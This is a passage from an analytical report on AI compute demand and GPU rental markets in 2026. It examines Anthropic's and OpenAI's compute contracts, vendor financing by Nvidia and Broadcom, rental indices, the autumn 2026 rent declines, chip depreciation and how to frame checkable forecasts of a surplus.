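| Broadcom | about $161bn | $32bn | Only after a default |
| Google | at least $115bn | $16bn | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | at least $110bn | $11bn | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $45bn | $7bn | Only after a breach, or for undelivered capacity |
| SpaceXAI | up to $121bn | $37bn | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Suppose Anthropic has a 40 per cent chance of keeping the SpaceXAI contract for a full year and can pay 90 per cent of what it owes. The expected payment is ($66 billion + 0.4 × $37 billion) × 0.9, or about $73 billion, almost 30 per cent less than the headline figure.

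Lifetime totals make the commitments look firmer than they are in the near term. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) reports that Anthropic either could not cancel about 80 per cent of the $518 billion in its earlier draft prospectus or had to pay it regardless of use. In the yearly figures above, the share is only 64 per cent, because the SpaceXAI contract is large, short and easy to leave. The updated prospectus puts the total at $895.4 billion through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). The difference between the two totals does not measure new demand, because they cover different periods and kinds of spending.

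Suppliers can also fail to deliver. Either side can cancel $34.9 billion of Anthropic's contract with the neocloud Lambda if Lambda does not secure a lease on the building in time.

Anthropic can probably pay its compute bills for the next year or two. If revenue stays at its third-quarter pace, and partner fees and marketing still take 19 per cent of it, the company would have about $54 billion a year left. That is $49 billion less than its average yearly compute bill, without counting salaries. UA.News puts its cash, short-term investments and bank credit lines at $146.6 billion at the end of September, which would cover the gap for up to three years. Payments will also start below the average, because suppliers deliver the capacity in stages.

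OpenAI depends more on new funding than Anthropic does, so a forecaster should discount its contracts more heavily. OpenAI reportedly had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. It now expects to spend about $750 billion on compute through 2030, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited in The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs*.

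Signed contracts leave out smaller customers who pay by the hour, and companies such as Google and Meta that use their own chips. Contracts can also hide a surplus. If Anthropic pays for capacity it doesn't need, it may rent the spare chips to others where its contracts allow, which would push down prices.

### Does cheaper AI raise demand for chips?

Price elasticity measures how strongly use responds to price. Suppose customers rent a million chip-hours at $4 each, for a total of $4 million, and the price then halves. If use rises to 2.5 million hours, spending increases to $5 million. If use rises only to 1.6 million hours, spending drops to $3.2 million. With a constant elasticity:

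- new spending ÷ old spending = (new price ÷ old price) raised to the power of (1 − elasticity)

Spending rises after a price cut if the elasticity of demand is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. The Jevons paradox is the claim that greater efficiency can raise total use of a resource. The economist William Stanley Jevons made this claim about coal in 1865.

The effect of cheaper tokens on demand for chips also depends on why they became cheaper. If better software halves the compute per token and the developer halves its price, demand for chips rises only if customers use more than twice as many tokens. If the developer instead halves its price by accepting a lower margin, any increase in tokens requires more chips. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost per task by about 40 per cent, through both lower prices and greater efficiency, while preserving its margins. That suggests the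 compute per task fell by a similar amount, so customers would have to run about 67 per cent more tasks to use the same number of chips.

Prices and rents in 2026 seem to support the Jevons argument. Kress said that token prices had fallen by nearly 60 per cent since May, while rents for Nvidia's B300 had risen by more than 60 per cent since its introduction. Parekh (2026) reports in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that between late August and late November, Anthropic's token prices fell by 49 per cent and B200 rents rose by 48 per cent. If cheaper tokens had simply reduced the need for chips, rents should have fallen.

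But Anthropic's revenue does not show that the price cuts caused the growth. Revenue rose by $6.9 billion between the first and second quarters, before most of the fall in token prices, and by only $5.2 billion between the second and third. The cuts may still have prevented a sharper slowdown.

Rents could have risen for other reasons:

- Models became more useful, so customers would have bought more even at the old prices. Jensen Huang attributes much of Nvidia's demand to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and use more compute, according to Fortune (2026).
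- A shortage of powered buildings kept finished chips out of the rental market.
- Developers rented more chips for research, which has little to do with what customers pay per token.

Rents for several Nvidia chips fell in November, although tokens had become much cheaper. The data show that demand grew fast enough to outweigh efficiency gains for most of 2026, but they don't provide an elasticity (how much demand changes when price changes) that a forecaster could apply to 2027. A better test would measure how much customers' use of the same model changed after a price cut and compare that with the change among similar customers whose price stayed the same.

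### Several suppliers, the same few buyers

In November 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that several chipmakers were each planning production assuming that OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others would buy huge volumes from them, according to Fakti. He still thought supply was behind demand in the short term. Suppose a developer needs 4 GW and talks to four suppliers about 2 GW each. If every supplier plans to win its 2 GW, together they prepare 8 GW for a buyer that will take 4. Unlike the bullwhip effect, this problem can arise without anyone placing an inflated order.

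Forecasters risk counting the same demand twice because the largest developers can switch suppliers. Anthropic moves work between Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, and OpenAI intends to buy Google's chips too, according to Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*. In 2025, OpenAI announced partnerships with Nvidia, Broadcom, Oracle and AMD for more than 30 GW, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"* (2026). Those partnerships alone would fill OpenAI's 30 GW plan for 2030, so Google's chips would probably replace some of the others. A forecaster can cap OpenAI's total demand at what it can power and pay for, then divide that total between suppliers.

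Losing one large buyer would affect many sellers. OpenAI accounted for 45 per cent of Microsoft's backlog in February, according to Advisor Perspectives. Anthropic's income is also concentrated. Two customers provided about a fifth of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and about 80 per cent of its revenue depended on how much customers used its services, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). If those two customers use less, Anthropic's income drops at once, but it still owes most of its compute bills.

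Nvidia's sales by type of buyer are more useful for forecasting demand than its sales by direct customer, which can give a misleading picture of concentration. Three direct customers accounted for about 36 per cent of its revenue in the quarter that ended in October, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026), but some direct customers build servers for many other companies. Tom's Hardware reports that hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of data-centre equipment in that quarter, 71 per cent more than a year earlier. Neoclouds, industrial companies and other enterprises bought $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Many neoclouds have weaker finances than hyperscalers, so the faster-growing group of buyers also depends more on credit.

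### When the seller helps the buyer pay

Nvidia finances some of this demand. It can promise to pay for part of a data centre's capacity if nobody else does, which helps the owner borrow. It can then take a share of the revenue above an agreed minimum. Suppose a neocloud buys $10 billion of Nvidia equipment backed by such a promise. Nvidia records a $10 billion sale, but nobody has yet agreed to use the chips. A demand forecast should leave out the sale and the promise, and count the capacity only once it has a final user.

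At the end of October Nvidia had $32 billion of conditional agreements with neoclouds, which take effect only if the neoclouds obtain financing and get the equipment running. That is about 7 per cent of a year's data-centre sales at the latest quarterly pace, so leaving it out would not change the forecast much. Nvidia has also given guarantees of up to $118 billion, but up to $105 billion is for a campus in Ohio where OpenAI will lease nine buildings. Those guarantees start only as each building opens, and the first should open in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026). That year begins in early 2028, so the campus adds nothing to demand in 2027.

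Nvidia's $500 billion plan to help customers borrow against their GPUs could matter more. Nvidia may support up to 25 per cent of a project, and outside investors would provide the loans, according to The National's *Nvidia turns to Wall Street giants to raise $500bn for AI infrastructure* (2026). But the $500 billion is not yet evidence of demand. The agreements with the six investment firms are not binding, according to Lilly's *NVIDIA Rallies $500 Billion Wall Street Alliance To Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). Waters (2026), a newsletter writer who expects a bust, cites a New York Times report that the plan had produced no completed loans by 13 November.

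Other chip suppliers do the same. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a $63 billion purchase of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic to lease, and Broadcom could owe about $43 billion if Anthropic stops paying. Anthropic may also pay some of its rent by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares.

Burry calls Nvidia's arrangements circular. Nvidia argues that neoclouds and model developers have real demand but can't borrow on good terms. Both can be right about different deals, because a guarantee helps to meet existing demand if the data centre has paying users but only postpones the loss if it is empty. It therefore helps to ask who will use the chips, and whether that user could still pay without the seller's support.

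### Will demand keep up with supply?

The best argument that demand for compute will keep growing is that customers are paying much more for AI than they were a year ago. The number of organisations paying Anthropic $100,000 or more a year rose from under 1,000 to almost 12,000 in twelve months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, and the company says customers want more than it can supply. If new compute earned nearly as much as existing compute, Anthropic would have good reason to keep buying. The buyers are also becoming more varied. In August, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said customers other than hyperscalers made up about half of the company's business and their purchases were doubling every year.

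However, $2.08 is an average from a period of shortage. Anthropic had ordered its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so it could not add capacity to match the surge in demand. In the second quarter, its compute costs rose to four times their level a year earlier, while its revenue rose to almost 15 times, according to Hindustan Times. The next dollar of compute may earn less, and Anthropic warns that its margins may shrink as new hardware arrives.

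Sceptics can point out that payments are coming due just as growth slows. If Anthropic keeps spending 55 per cent of its revenue on compute, it needs revenue of $187 billion a year to support the $103 billion of contracts, 2.8 times its third-quarter pace. Its revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter, and at that rate it would reach $187 billion a year within three quarters. It would take nearly six quarters if revenue grew by 20 per cent a quarter, and nearly eleven at 10 per cent.

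A developer can correctly predict that AI will become extremely capable and still buy too much compute if it gets the timing wrong. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in early 2026 that if he bought $1 trillion of compute for the end of 2027 and revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He expected extremely capable AI within a few years, but warned that a company that bought compute for mid-2027 could go bankrupt if the technology arrived in mid-2028. Revenue could then take years to follow, since a new drug, for example, still needs manufacturing and regulatory approval.

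Existing contracts and the shortage of powered buildings make a collapse in demand unlikely in early 2027. After that, the optimistic case depends on revenue growing much faster than 20 per cent a quarter. Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue will be an early test. Revenue will be about $24 billion if growth stays at 45 per cent and $20 billion if it slows to 20 per cent.

### What could change demand within a year

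A sudden efficiency gain would affect inference first. If Anthropic cut the compute per task by 40 per cent and customers ran no more tasks than before, it would free at most 11 per cent of its total compute, because serving customers takes at most 27 per cent. It could use the freed chips for research. A technique that also reduced the compute needed for training could free much more, although researchers might respond by running more experiments.

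Funding can change faster than the technology. Waters reports that lenders who had lent 80 per cent of a GPU's value over the summer later wanted to lend only 50 to 60 per cent. A neocloud with $1 billion in cash could buy $5 billion of chips under the old terms, but only $2 billion to $2.5 billion under the new ones. Waters reports that OpenAI had raised about $15 billion by 12 November, of the $30 billion or more it wanted. Hyperscalers can also cut their orders quickly. Tunguz notes that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, has said the company can slow its spending on processors, its largest capital cost, if demand changes.

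Regulation can remove buyers or move them elsewhere. The US rule of November 2026 stops some Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in South-East Asia. Parekh reports that SemiAnalysis expects this to make more chips available in the United States. Anthropic has been in dispute with the US government, which designated it a supply-chain risk. Restrictions on one large developer might send its customers to a competitor, so total demand for compute could fall by less than that developer's demand does.

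A pause in training would reduce developers' use of compute before it reduced their payments for it. If the five developers in Epoch AI's table had each been using half of their compute for research and training at the end of 2025, stopping all of that work would have freed about 3 million H100e, or 15 per cent of the world total. A pause that covered only final training runs would free less, since Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments and other research. Developers short of compute could use the freed chips to serve customers, and most of Anthropic's contracts would oblige it to keep paying. Rents would fall only if the pause lasted long enough for developers to sublet chips, cancel the contracts they can leave, or order less for the following year.

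## Read rental prices, inventories and leases for signs of surplus

Rents for AI chips change every day, while company accounts show changes in demand months late. A forecaster can look for early signs of a surplus in these rents, dealers' stocks, expiring leases and the bonds of companies that own chips. These signals often conflict. In the first quarter of 2026, one widely quoted index of H100 rents fell by nearly 25%, while customers signing one-year contracts for the same chip paid more each month.

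### Which signals to trust

This table ranks seven signals by usefulness, weighing speed against the risk of a false alarm. The order is a judgement based mainly on the cases below.

| Signal | How early it moves | Reliability | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents on long contracts | Within weeks | High | Few deals are public, and terms differ |
| Large leases that customers don't renew | Months before the chips are free | High, once confirmed | The customer may want newer chips |
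| Spot rents | Within days | Low over weeks, better over a quarter | Small market, sharp swings |
| Resale prices | Weeks to months | Medium | Few confirmed sales |
| Unsold servers | Within weeks | Low to medium | Nobody publishes the normal level of stock |
| Neocloud bond yields | Within days | Low | The company's own debts |
| Chipmakers' inventories | Up to four months late | Medium | Unfinished work, stock held by others |

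Spot rents, the prices of chips rented by the hour or for a few weeks, give the most false alarms of a glut. The rent for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $2.31 an hour to $4.95 in six weeks in spring 2026, according to Tunguz, using an index from the market-data company Ornn. It then fell 31 per cent, from $6.11 on 30 May to $4.22 on 21 June, according to finanzen.net's *Alarmzeichen für NVIDIA-Aktie?* (2026). By early August, though, another tracker, Silicon Data, put the rent at $5.50 to $5.80, udn reports.

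Longer contracts cover most of the market. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) calls the rental price on one-year contracts the most sensitive sign of a shortage, because smaller customers compete for those contracts with large buyers who need extra capacity. A surplus should also show up quickly in that price.

Chip resale has a mixed record as a sign of surplus. Knight's *Nvidia AI GPU buyers are selling surplus hardware as supply constraints ease* reports that in February 2024 some owners were selling spare H100s, and the wait for new Nvidia chips had dropped from eleven months to three or four. One-year H100 rents had fallen 29 per cent by the end of that year, but Nvidia's sales kept growing. In China, resale did accompany a surplus. TechRadar's *Too many GPUs, not enough demand* reports that some data centres were removing Nvidia RTX 4090D cards and selling them, because usage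 was often below 20 per cent and the centres needed 70 per cent to break even. Some may also have been making room for newer chips.

Bond yields mix demand for chips with the borrower's other problems. CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded about 18 per cent in late November 2026, according to Waters, in *The Pump Before the Dump*. Yields on some of its debt had already reached 15 per cent in October, when chip rents were near their peak. The price of insurance against a CoreWeave default gives a rough probability:

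- chance of default within T years ≈ 1 − e^(−yearly premium × T ÷ share of the debt lost in a default)

Freedom Bunker's *Causing Sheer Chaos* (2026), a repost of market commentary, puts the premium for default insurance at about 13.1 per cent a year. If lenders would lose 60 per cent of their money in a default, that premium implies a five-year default probability of about 67 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also charge for taking the risk. Waters reports that banks were meanwhile arranging a $4.5 billion loan to CoreWeave, secured on its GPUs and tied to a contract with Meta. Lenders apparently had more confidence in Meta than in CoreWeave's balance sheet.

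Chipmakers' inventories change too late to help much. Nvidia's November results covered the quarter that ended in October, so chips it failed to sell in November will not appear in its accounts until early 2027. Servers that dealers can't sell may never appear there, since Nvidia has already recorded its own sale.

### How a rental index is built

CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft method for a financial index, sets out the steps. Every hour, the index would:

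1. collect asking prices for on-demand H100 rentals from 15 neoclouds and marketplaces, leaving out hyperscalers;
2. convert them to dollars per chip-hour, remove duplicates and drop prices more than 24 hours old;
3. exclude any provider whose average price has moved by more than 33 per cent since its last accepted figure, or differs from the median provider's by more than 60 per cent;
4. average the remaining prices, giving no provider more than 25 per cent of the weight.

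Suppose one provider lists 60 machines at $2 an hour and four others list ten each at $3. The simple average of the 100 prices is $2.40. The cap cuts the large provider's weight from 60 to 25 per cent, which raises the index to $2.75. The choice of weights can therefore affect the index more than a month of price changes does.

Step 3 removes errors but could also hide a crash. If 11 of the 15 providers cut their prices by 40 per cent in the same hour, the index would exclude all 11. That would leave four providers, below the minimum of five, so the index would repeat the previous hour's value.

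SemiAnalysis's composite index for the H100 gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and blends in contract prices from a survey, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. SemiAnalysis also publishes a one-year contract index from a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. It checks the survey against actual deals, some of which it arranges itself.

Ornn says it uses only completed trades (*The Financial Infrastructure for the AI Economy*). In May 2026 it announced plans with Intercontinental Exchange for futures contracts based on its index (Chowdhry, 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*). If traders use them, forecasters will be able to see what rents the market expects on a given date. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz often cites Ornn's data as evidence that chips hold their value, and is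 also an investor in Ornn (a16z crypto, *Investing in Ornn*).

### Why prices for the same chip disagree

The H100 shows how far apart the measures can be. These are SemiAnalysis' figures in dollars per chip-hour, and the ranges cover the middle half of prices:

| | October 2025 | January 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite index | 2.84 | 2.82 | 2.80 |
| On-demand rental | 2.20–3.00 | 2.20–3.00 | Sold out |
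| One-year contract | 1.45–1.95 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.00–2.70 |

The midpoint for one-year contracts rose by 38 per cent, but the composite hardly moved. SemiAnalysis explains that providers usually set a fixed on-demand price and change it only when too many machines are unrented or none are left. Chips therefore sell out in a shortage before the asking price rises, and machines could stand unrented for some time in a surplus before it falls. Utilisation would be a better early signal than price, but providers rarely publish it.

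Completed deals can mislead as well. Ornn's index of H100 rents fell to about 23 per cent below its January level during the same quarter, according to iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), possibly because customers had already taken the best clusters and the remaining trades were for less attractive machines. Anyone relying on the index alone could have mistaken a severe shortage for a surplus. In October 2025, just as one-year H100 rents reached their low, the software company Cast AI made a similar mistake with cloud prices. It predicted a sharp fall in GPU prices over the coming quarters, according to Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse*.

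A three-year rent is roughly the average of the rents that both sides expect over the three years, before any adjustment for risk and prepayment. Suppose buyers expect rents of $7, $6 and $5 an hour in successive years, so they agree on $6. The spot rent then falls by 9 per cent to about $6.40, while the three-year rent falls by 30 per cent to $4.20. If buyers expect to pay $6.40 in the first year, they must now expect an average of about $3.10 in the second and third, 44 per cent less than before. Contract rents can therefore fall much more than spot rents if buyers expect plenty of chips later.

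Chinese owners showed no such pessimism in their offers in early autumn. SMM reports that 134,000 yuan a month looked like a workable spot rent for an eight-chip H200 server in September 2026. SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up* (2026) reports that in October another owner offered H200 servers on a five-year contract at 132,000 yuan a month each, or about $3.40 per chip-hour. The servers were in different regions, but an owner who expected rents to collapse would probably have accepted a lower price to secure a tenant for five years.

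Rents can be compared fairly only when the chip, contract length, cluster size and network are the same. SMM's *910B4 Breaks 20,000, H800 Hits New Low* (2026) reports that single H100 cards were becoming harder to rent out in China while rents for whole servers kept rising. A lower hourly rent also may not save the customer money. In a hypothetical example in Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* (2026), the rent falls by 10 per cent but the job takes 20 per cent more hours, so the customer pays 8 per cent more.

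### The price falls of autumn 2026

Rents rose quickly from late August. On Ornn's index, the B300 peaked in mid-October and the B200 in early November. By late November the B300 had fallen by 24 per cent, the H200 by 16 per cent and the B200 by about 9 per cent, according to Parekh. The B200 still cost 48 per cent more than in late August, so its peak must have been about 62 per cent above the August level. Liquid Compute's index showed the B300 falling by only 7 per cent, from $7.72 in late October to $7.19, according to Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* (2026). The two indices may differ partly because they measure from different dates.

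On 25 November SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had cut its asking prices for small, short-term clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. It also said that Anthropic would probably not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. According to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* (2026), SpaceX was offering those H200s to other customers from early 2027 at around $5 an hour, 23 per cent below Ornn's price of $6.53.

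At that price, the 50,000 chips would bring in $2.2 billion a year if SpaceX kept them all rented year-round. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX should reach about $37 billion a year once SpaceX delivers all the contracted capacity, so the H200s are a small part of the relationship. But IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* (2026) reports that Anthropic executives told analysts the whole agreement would not continue past the second quarter of 2027. If that is right, SpaceX will have far more than 50,000 chips to rent out again.

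The Information published *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* on 30 November. According to NOWnews' summary, server sellers were offering discounts and faster delivery to clear their stock. An executive at a company that runs AI models for customers said multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped by 30 to 40 per cent within weeks. Eugene Cheah, who runs Featherless AI, had just agreed three- to five-year leases on two kinds of Blackwell chip at up to 20 per cent below the October average. At a trading event for GPU contracts, 59 per cent of participants wanted to sell and 23 per cent wanted to buy. Spot rents had recovered slightly by then.

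Reports in early December differed on whether rents were falling. SemiAnalysis reported that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 had fallen by 10 per cent in November, the first monthly fall for many contract types, but denied that demand was weak, according to Investing.com's *Musk: Mietpreise für große KI-Chip-Cluster steigen kräftig* (2026). Brokers said some AI companies had rented too much capacity and were reselling the excess. Yet TechCrunch reported on 3 December that three index providers saw fairly stable rents, according to 聯合新聞網's *周末鬼故事多一則？* (2026). Most of the providers' data came from neoclouds, so it offers little information about the hyperscalers that dominate demand.

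Much of this story remains unconfirmed. Sen reports that SpaceX, Anthropic and Nvidia did not immediately respond to questions about the SemiAnalysis note. Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic has confirmed that the H200 lease will end, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026), and accounts differ on whether it would end in early or mid-2027. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said on 18 November that Anthropic would very likely keep renting and wanted much more capacity, possibly another 10 GW, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026). No contract for that extra capacity has been announced. One unnamed executive is the only source for the 30 to 40 per cent fall in multi-year rents.

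### Five explanations

A general surplus would explain why spot rents, contract rents and server prices all weakened within a few weeks. The number of sellers at the trading event and the companies reselling rented chips are also consistent with a surplus. But one event is a poor sample of the market, and anyone with chips to sell has a reason to attend. Spot rents also fell less than the B200's spot rent did in June, and that fall was a false alarm. The fall in contract rents is more worrying, because there were no similar false alarms in contract rents earlier in the year.

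New Street Research, an equity research firm, thinks SpaceX was bringing small customers' prices close to what large customers already paid, CafeF reports. Google's contract supports this. Gulf News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX signs pre-IPO deal to provide AI computing to Google* (2026) reports that Google pays $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs. That is about $11.50 per chip-hour, within the new $10 to $12 range. However, small customers had been willing to pay more in October, so something must have given them alternatives. Even the reduced price was 39 to 67 per cent above Liquid Compute's B300 index. SpaceX may have been charging too much for small clusters and had to move closer to the market price. That would explain its price cut, but not why prices fell at other providers.

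Musk says rents are rising for large, well-connected clusters and falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs, and that SpaceX's average rent is going up (IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁* (2026)). This is plausible, because large training runs need large, well-connected clusters, while inference can run on smaller ones. But SpaceX profits if customers believe large clusters are scarce, and Musk has not published the rents. The offer of 50,000 H200s below the market price seems to contradict him, though those chips are older. Anthropic uses Colossus 1, the data centre it leased from SpaceX in 2026, for inference, partly because the site's mix of chips made it inefficient for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* (2026).

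Customers may also be reluctant to commit to today's chips because Nvidia's Rubin generation will arrive in large numbers in 2027. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Wanted 30,000 Nvidia Racks but May Get 20,000* (2026) reports that an analyst at GF Securities expects 96,000 racks of 72 Rubin chips that year, or 6.9 million chips, with 20,000 racks going to SpaceX. That gives SpaceX a good reason to find tenants for its H200s now. The $5 offer is for a huge cluster that customers would receive months later, so some discount from the current spot rent is normal. Ageing alone doesn't explain the pattern on Ornn's index, because the B300 is the newest of the three chips and its rent fell the most.

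Chips redirected from Asia could explain the B300's larger fall in rent. Mint reports that after the US restricted Chinese companies' use of chips abroad, sellers began offering thousands of B300s that data centres had apparently bought to serve those companies. Jack Duhamel, who runs the marketplace GPU Mart, linked the extra listings directly to the rule. But the US government announced the rule on 16 November, about a month after the B300's rent peaked, so unless sellers saw it coming, it worsened a fall that had already begun.

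Several of these explanations can be true together. The following evidence would help to separate them:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| General surplus | Rents fall for all chips, cluster sizes and contract lengths, and more machines stand empty |
| Small customers paying bulk rates | Small-cluster rents settle near $11.50, while large customers' rents stay the same |
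| Large clusters still scarce | Signed rents rise for blocks of more than 5,000 chips, with the same chip and contract length |
| New generation coming | The oldest chips fall most, and rents for 2027 and 2028 fall more than current rents |
| Chips redirected from Asia | B300 rents fall most after 16 November, then recover once new customers have taken the chips |

The 50,000 H200s will be a useful test of demand. If SpaceX quickly finds a tenant at about $5, demand for large clusters is still strong, even for older chips. If the cluster stands empty or rents for much less, a general surplus becomes more likely. It also matters whether Anthropic replaces its H200s with newer chips, because not replacing them would mean it is cutting its demand for compute.

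### How far the rent of an H200 could fall

The reported rents were still well above what the chips cost to own and run. An H200 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so its power costs about $0.11 an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Colossus 1 has a similar amount of power per GPU, with 300 megawatts for over 220,000 GPUs.

The price floors use the formulas from the earlier H100 example. If all running costs, including power, repairs and staff, come to $2,100 a year and the owner sells 7,000 hours, the shutdown price is 30 cents an hour. IT之家 puts the cost of SpaceX's expansion at about $30 billion per gigawatt, or $42,000 for 1.4 kilowatts. Adding repayment of that sum over five years at 10 per cent interest brings the full-cost price to $1.88 an hour.

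Both the investment and the chip's useful life are uncertain. The higher cost in the next table comes from the earlier estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt for newer data centres.

| Years to repay the investment | Full-cost price at $42,000 per chip | Full-cost price at $70,000 per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $2.71 | $4.32 |
| 5 | $1.88 | $2.94 |
| 6 | $1.68 | $2.60 |

The reported $5 offer is above all six results, so it would not by itself show a surplus of H200s. Under the five-year, $42,000 assumptions, the rent would have to fall by another 62 per cent to reach the full-cost price, and by 94 per cent before SpaceX had reason to switch the chips off.

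When powered space is scarce, an owner may remove old chips much sooner to make room for new ones. Suppose a B300 and its share of the server cost $50,000, or $1.88 per hour sold, and draw 2.1 kilowatts in total. At a rent of $7.19 an hour, the B300 earns $5.31 after that cost, or about $2.53 per kilowatt. An H200, which draws 1.4 kilowatts, would have to rent for about $3.50 an hour to match this. Below that rent, the owner would earn more by installing a B300 in the same space, and the H200 would probably go to someone with spare power. In a general surplus, B300 rents would fall too, making replacement less attractive.

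Rents for newer chips have less room to fall before they reach full cost, especially on long contracts. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300s, or 2.1 kilowatts each. At $30 to $50 billion per gigawatt and $3,100 a year in running costs per chip, the full-cost price is about $2.20 to $3.50 per chip-hour if a customer pays for every hour over five years. The Nebius contracts worth $20 to $25 million per megawatt come to about $4.80 to $5.90. A fall of 30 to 40 per cent, which the unnamed executive reported for some chips, would bring rents at that level down to between $2.90 and $4.20. Some new multi-year leases may therefore already be close to full cost, while spot rents are still far above it. A surplus could appear in these leases first, which is another reason to rank them above spot rents.

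### How long chips stay useful

Depreciation is the accounting charge that spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life. Under the simplest method, straight-line, the charge for a $42,000 chip is $7,000 a year over six years or $14,000 a year over three. The owner has already paid for the chip, so the choice of lifespan doesn't affect its cash. But assuming a longer life raises reported profits in the early years, which can make further investment look more attractive.

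Cloud companies and neoclouds often assume that chips have a useful life of six years, while some critics think about three years is more accurate, according to iXBT. Michael Burry's charge that cloud companies understate depreciation seemed stronger in 2025, when many observers expected Blackwell to make Hopper chips much less valuable. The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract had fallen from about $2.80 an hour in early 2024 to $1.70 in October 2025, or roughly 26 per cent a year.

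Rising rents then favoured the companies. SemiAnalysis reports that by early 2026 some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. According to Asianet Newsable, Andreessen Horowitz found in October that rents for every GPU it tracked were 9 to 143 per cent above the level implied by six-year straight-line depreciation. iXBT describes the same percentages as increases since January, so the baseline is unclear. Either way, rents rose during ten months in which a six-year schedule would have written off about 14 per cent of a chip's original cost.

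Prices for used chips can also help reveal a surplus. A reseller listed a retired Nvidia supercomputer with 9,600 A100s for $59.7 million, according to Mint's *IT hardware reseller lists GPUs from decommissioned Nvidia supercomputer on eBay*. That is about $6,200 per chip, including the servers, for a model introduced six years ago. But the listing ended without a confirmed sale, so the price shows only what the seller hoped to get.

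Both sides can be partly right, because a chip can remain usable for six years but earn most of its income much earlier. If its rent falls by 30 per cent a year, it earns about 75 per cent of its six-year income in the first three years. Straight-line depreciation over six years writes off only half of its cost in that time, so its remaining book value may be more than later rents can recover. At that rate, the rent on an H200 that starts at $5 would fall below $1.88 in under three years, but would take about eight to reach the shutdown price of 30 cents.

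Renewals during the 2026 shortage are weak evidence of how long chips would stay valuable in a surplus. If Rubin chips become plentiful in 2027 and H100 customers still renew at similar rents, the case for assuming a six-year chip life will be much stronger. If those customers leave, companies may have to shorten that assumed life and report lower profits, just as investors are deciding whether to fund the next round of data centres.

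## Turn the estimates into a dated probability of surplus

A useful forecast gives a probability for something that people can check later. In October 2026, Ken Griffin warned that GPU rents would go into "freefall" if supply exceeded demand, and the investor Michael Burry replied that this was "obvious to most with a working brain cell", IBTimes UK reports. Griffin's warning is hard to dispute, partly because he gave no date, price or type of chip.

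### Write a question that can be settled

People who disagree about AI should still be able to agree on the answer once the date has passed. The question therefore has to specify where the surplus would sit, the threshold, the source of the data and the date. "There will be a glut" could become any of these:

- **Installed chips:** will Ornn's index of H200 rents average less than $1.90 per chip-hour in December 2027?
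- **Contract rents:** will SemiAnalysis's one-year H100 rent for December 2027 be at least 40 per cent below its December 2026 value?
- **Unsold chips:** will Nvidia report an inventory charge above $4 billion for any quarter of its financial year ending in January 2028, and not attribute it to export rules?

The $1.90 threshold is the earlier illustrative full-cost price of an H200, rounded up. These questions could easily have different answers. If chips arrive faster than powered buildings, Nvidia might have to write off stock while rents stay high. If Nvidia cuts production in time, rents could collapse without a large charge. If customers expect more chips to become available later, one-year rents could fall by 40 per cent while hourly rents stay above full cost.

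In late 2026, a question about a "fall in GPU rents" would have led to an argument over the answer. SemiAnalysis already saw some surplus of GPUs in October, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, although rents were near their peak. In early December, the World Journal relayed reports of both stable rental indices and steep falls in multi-year rents.

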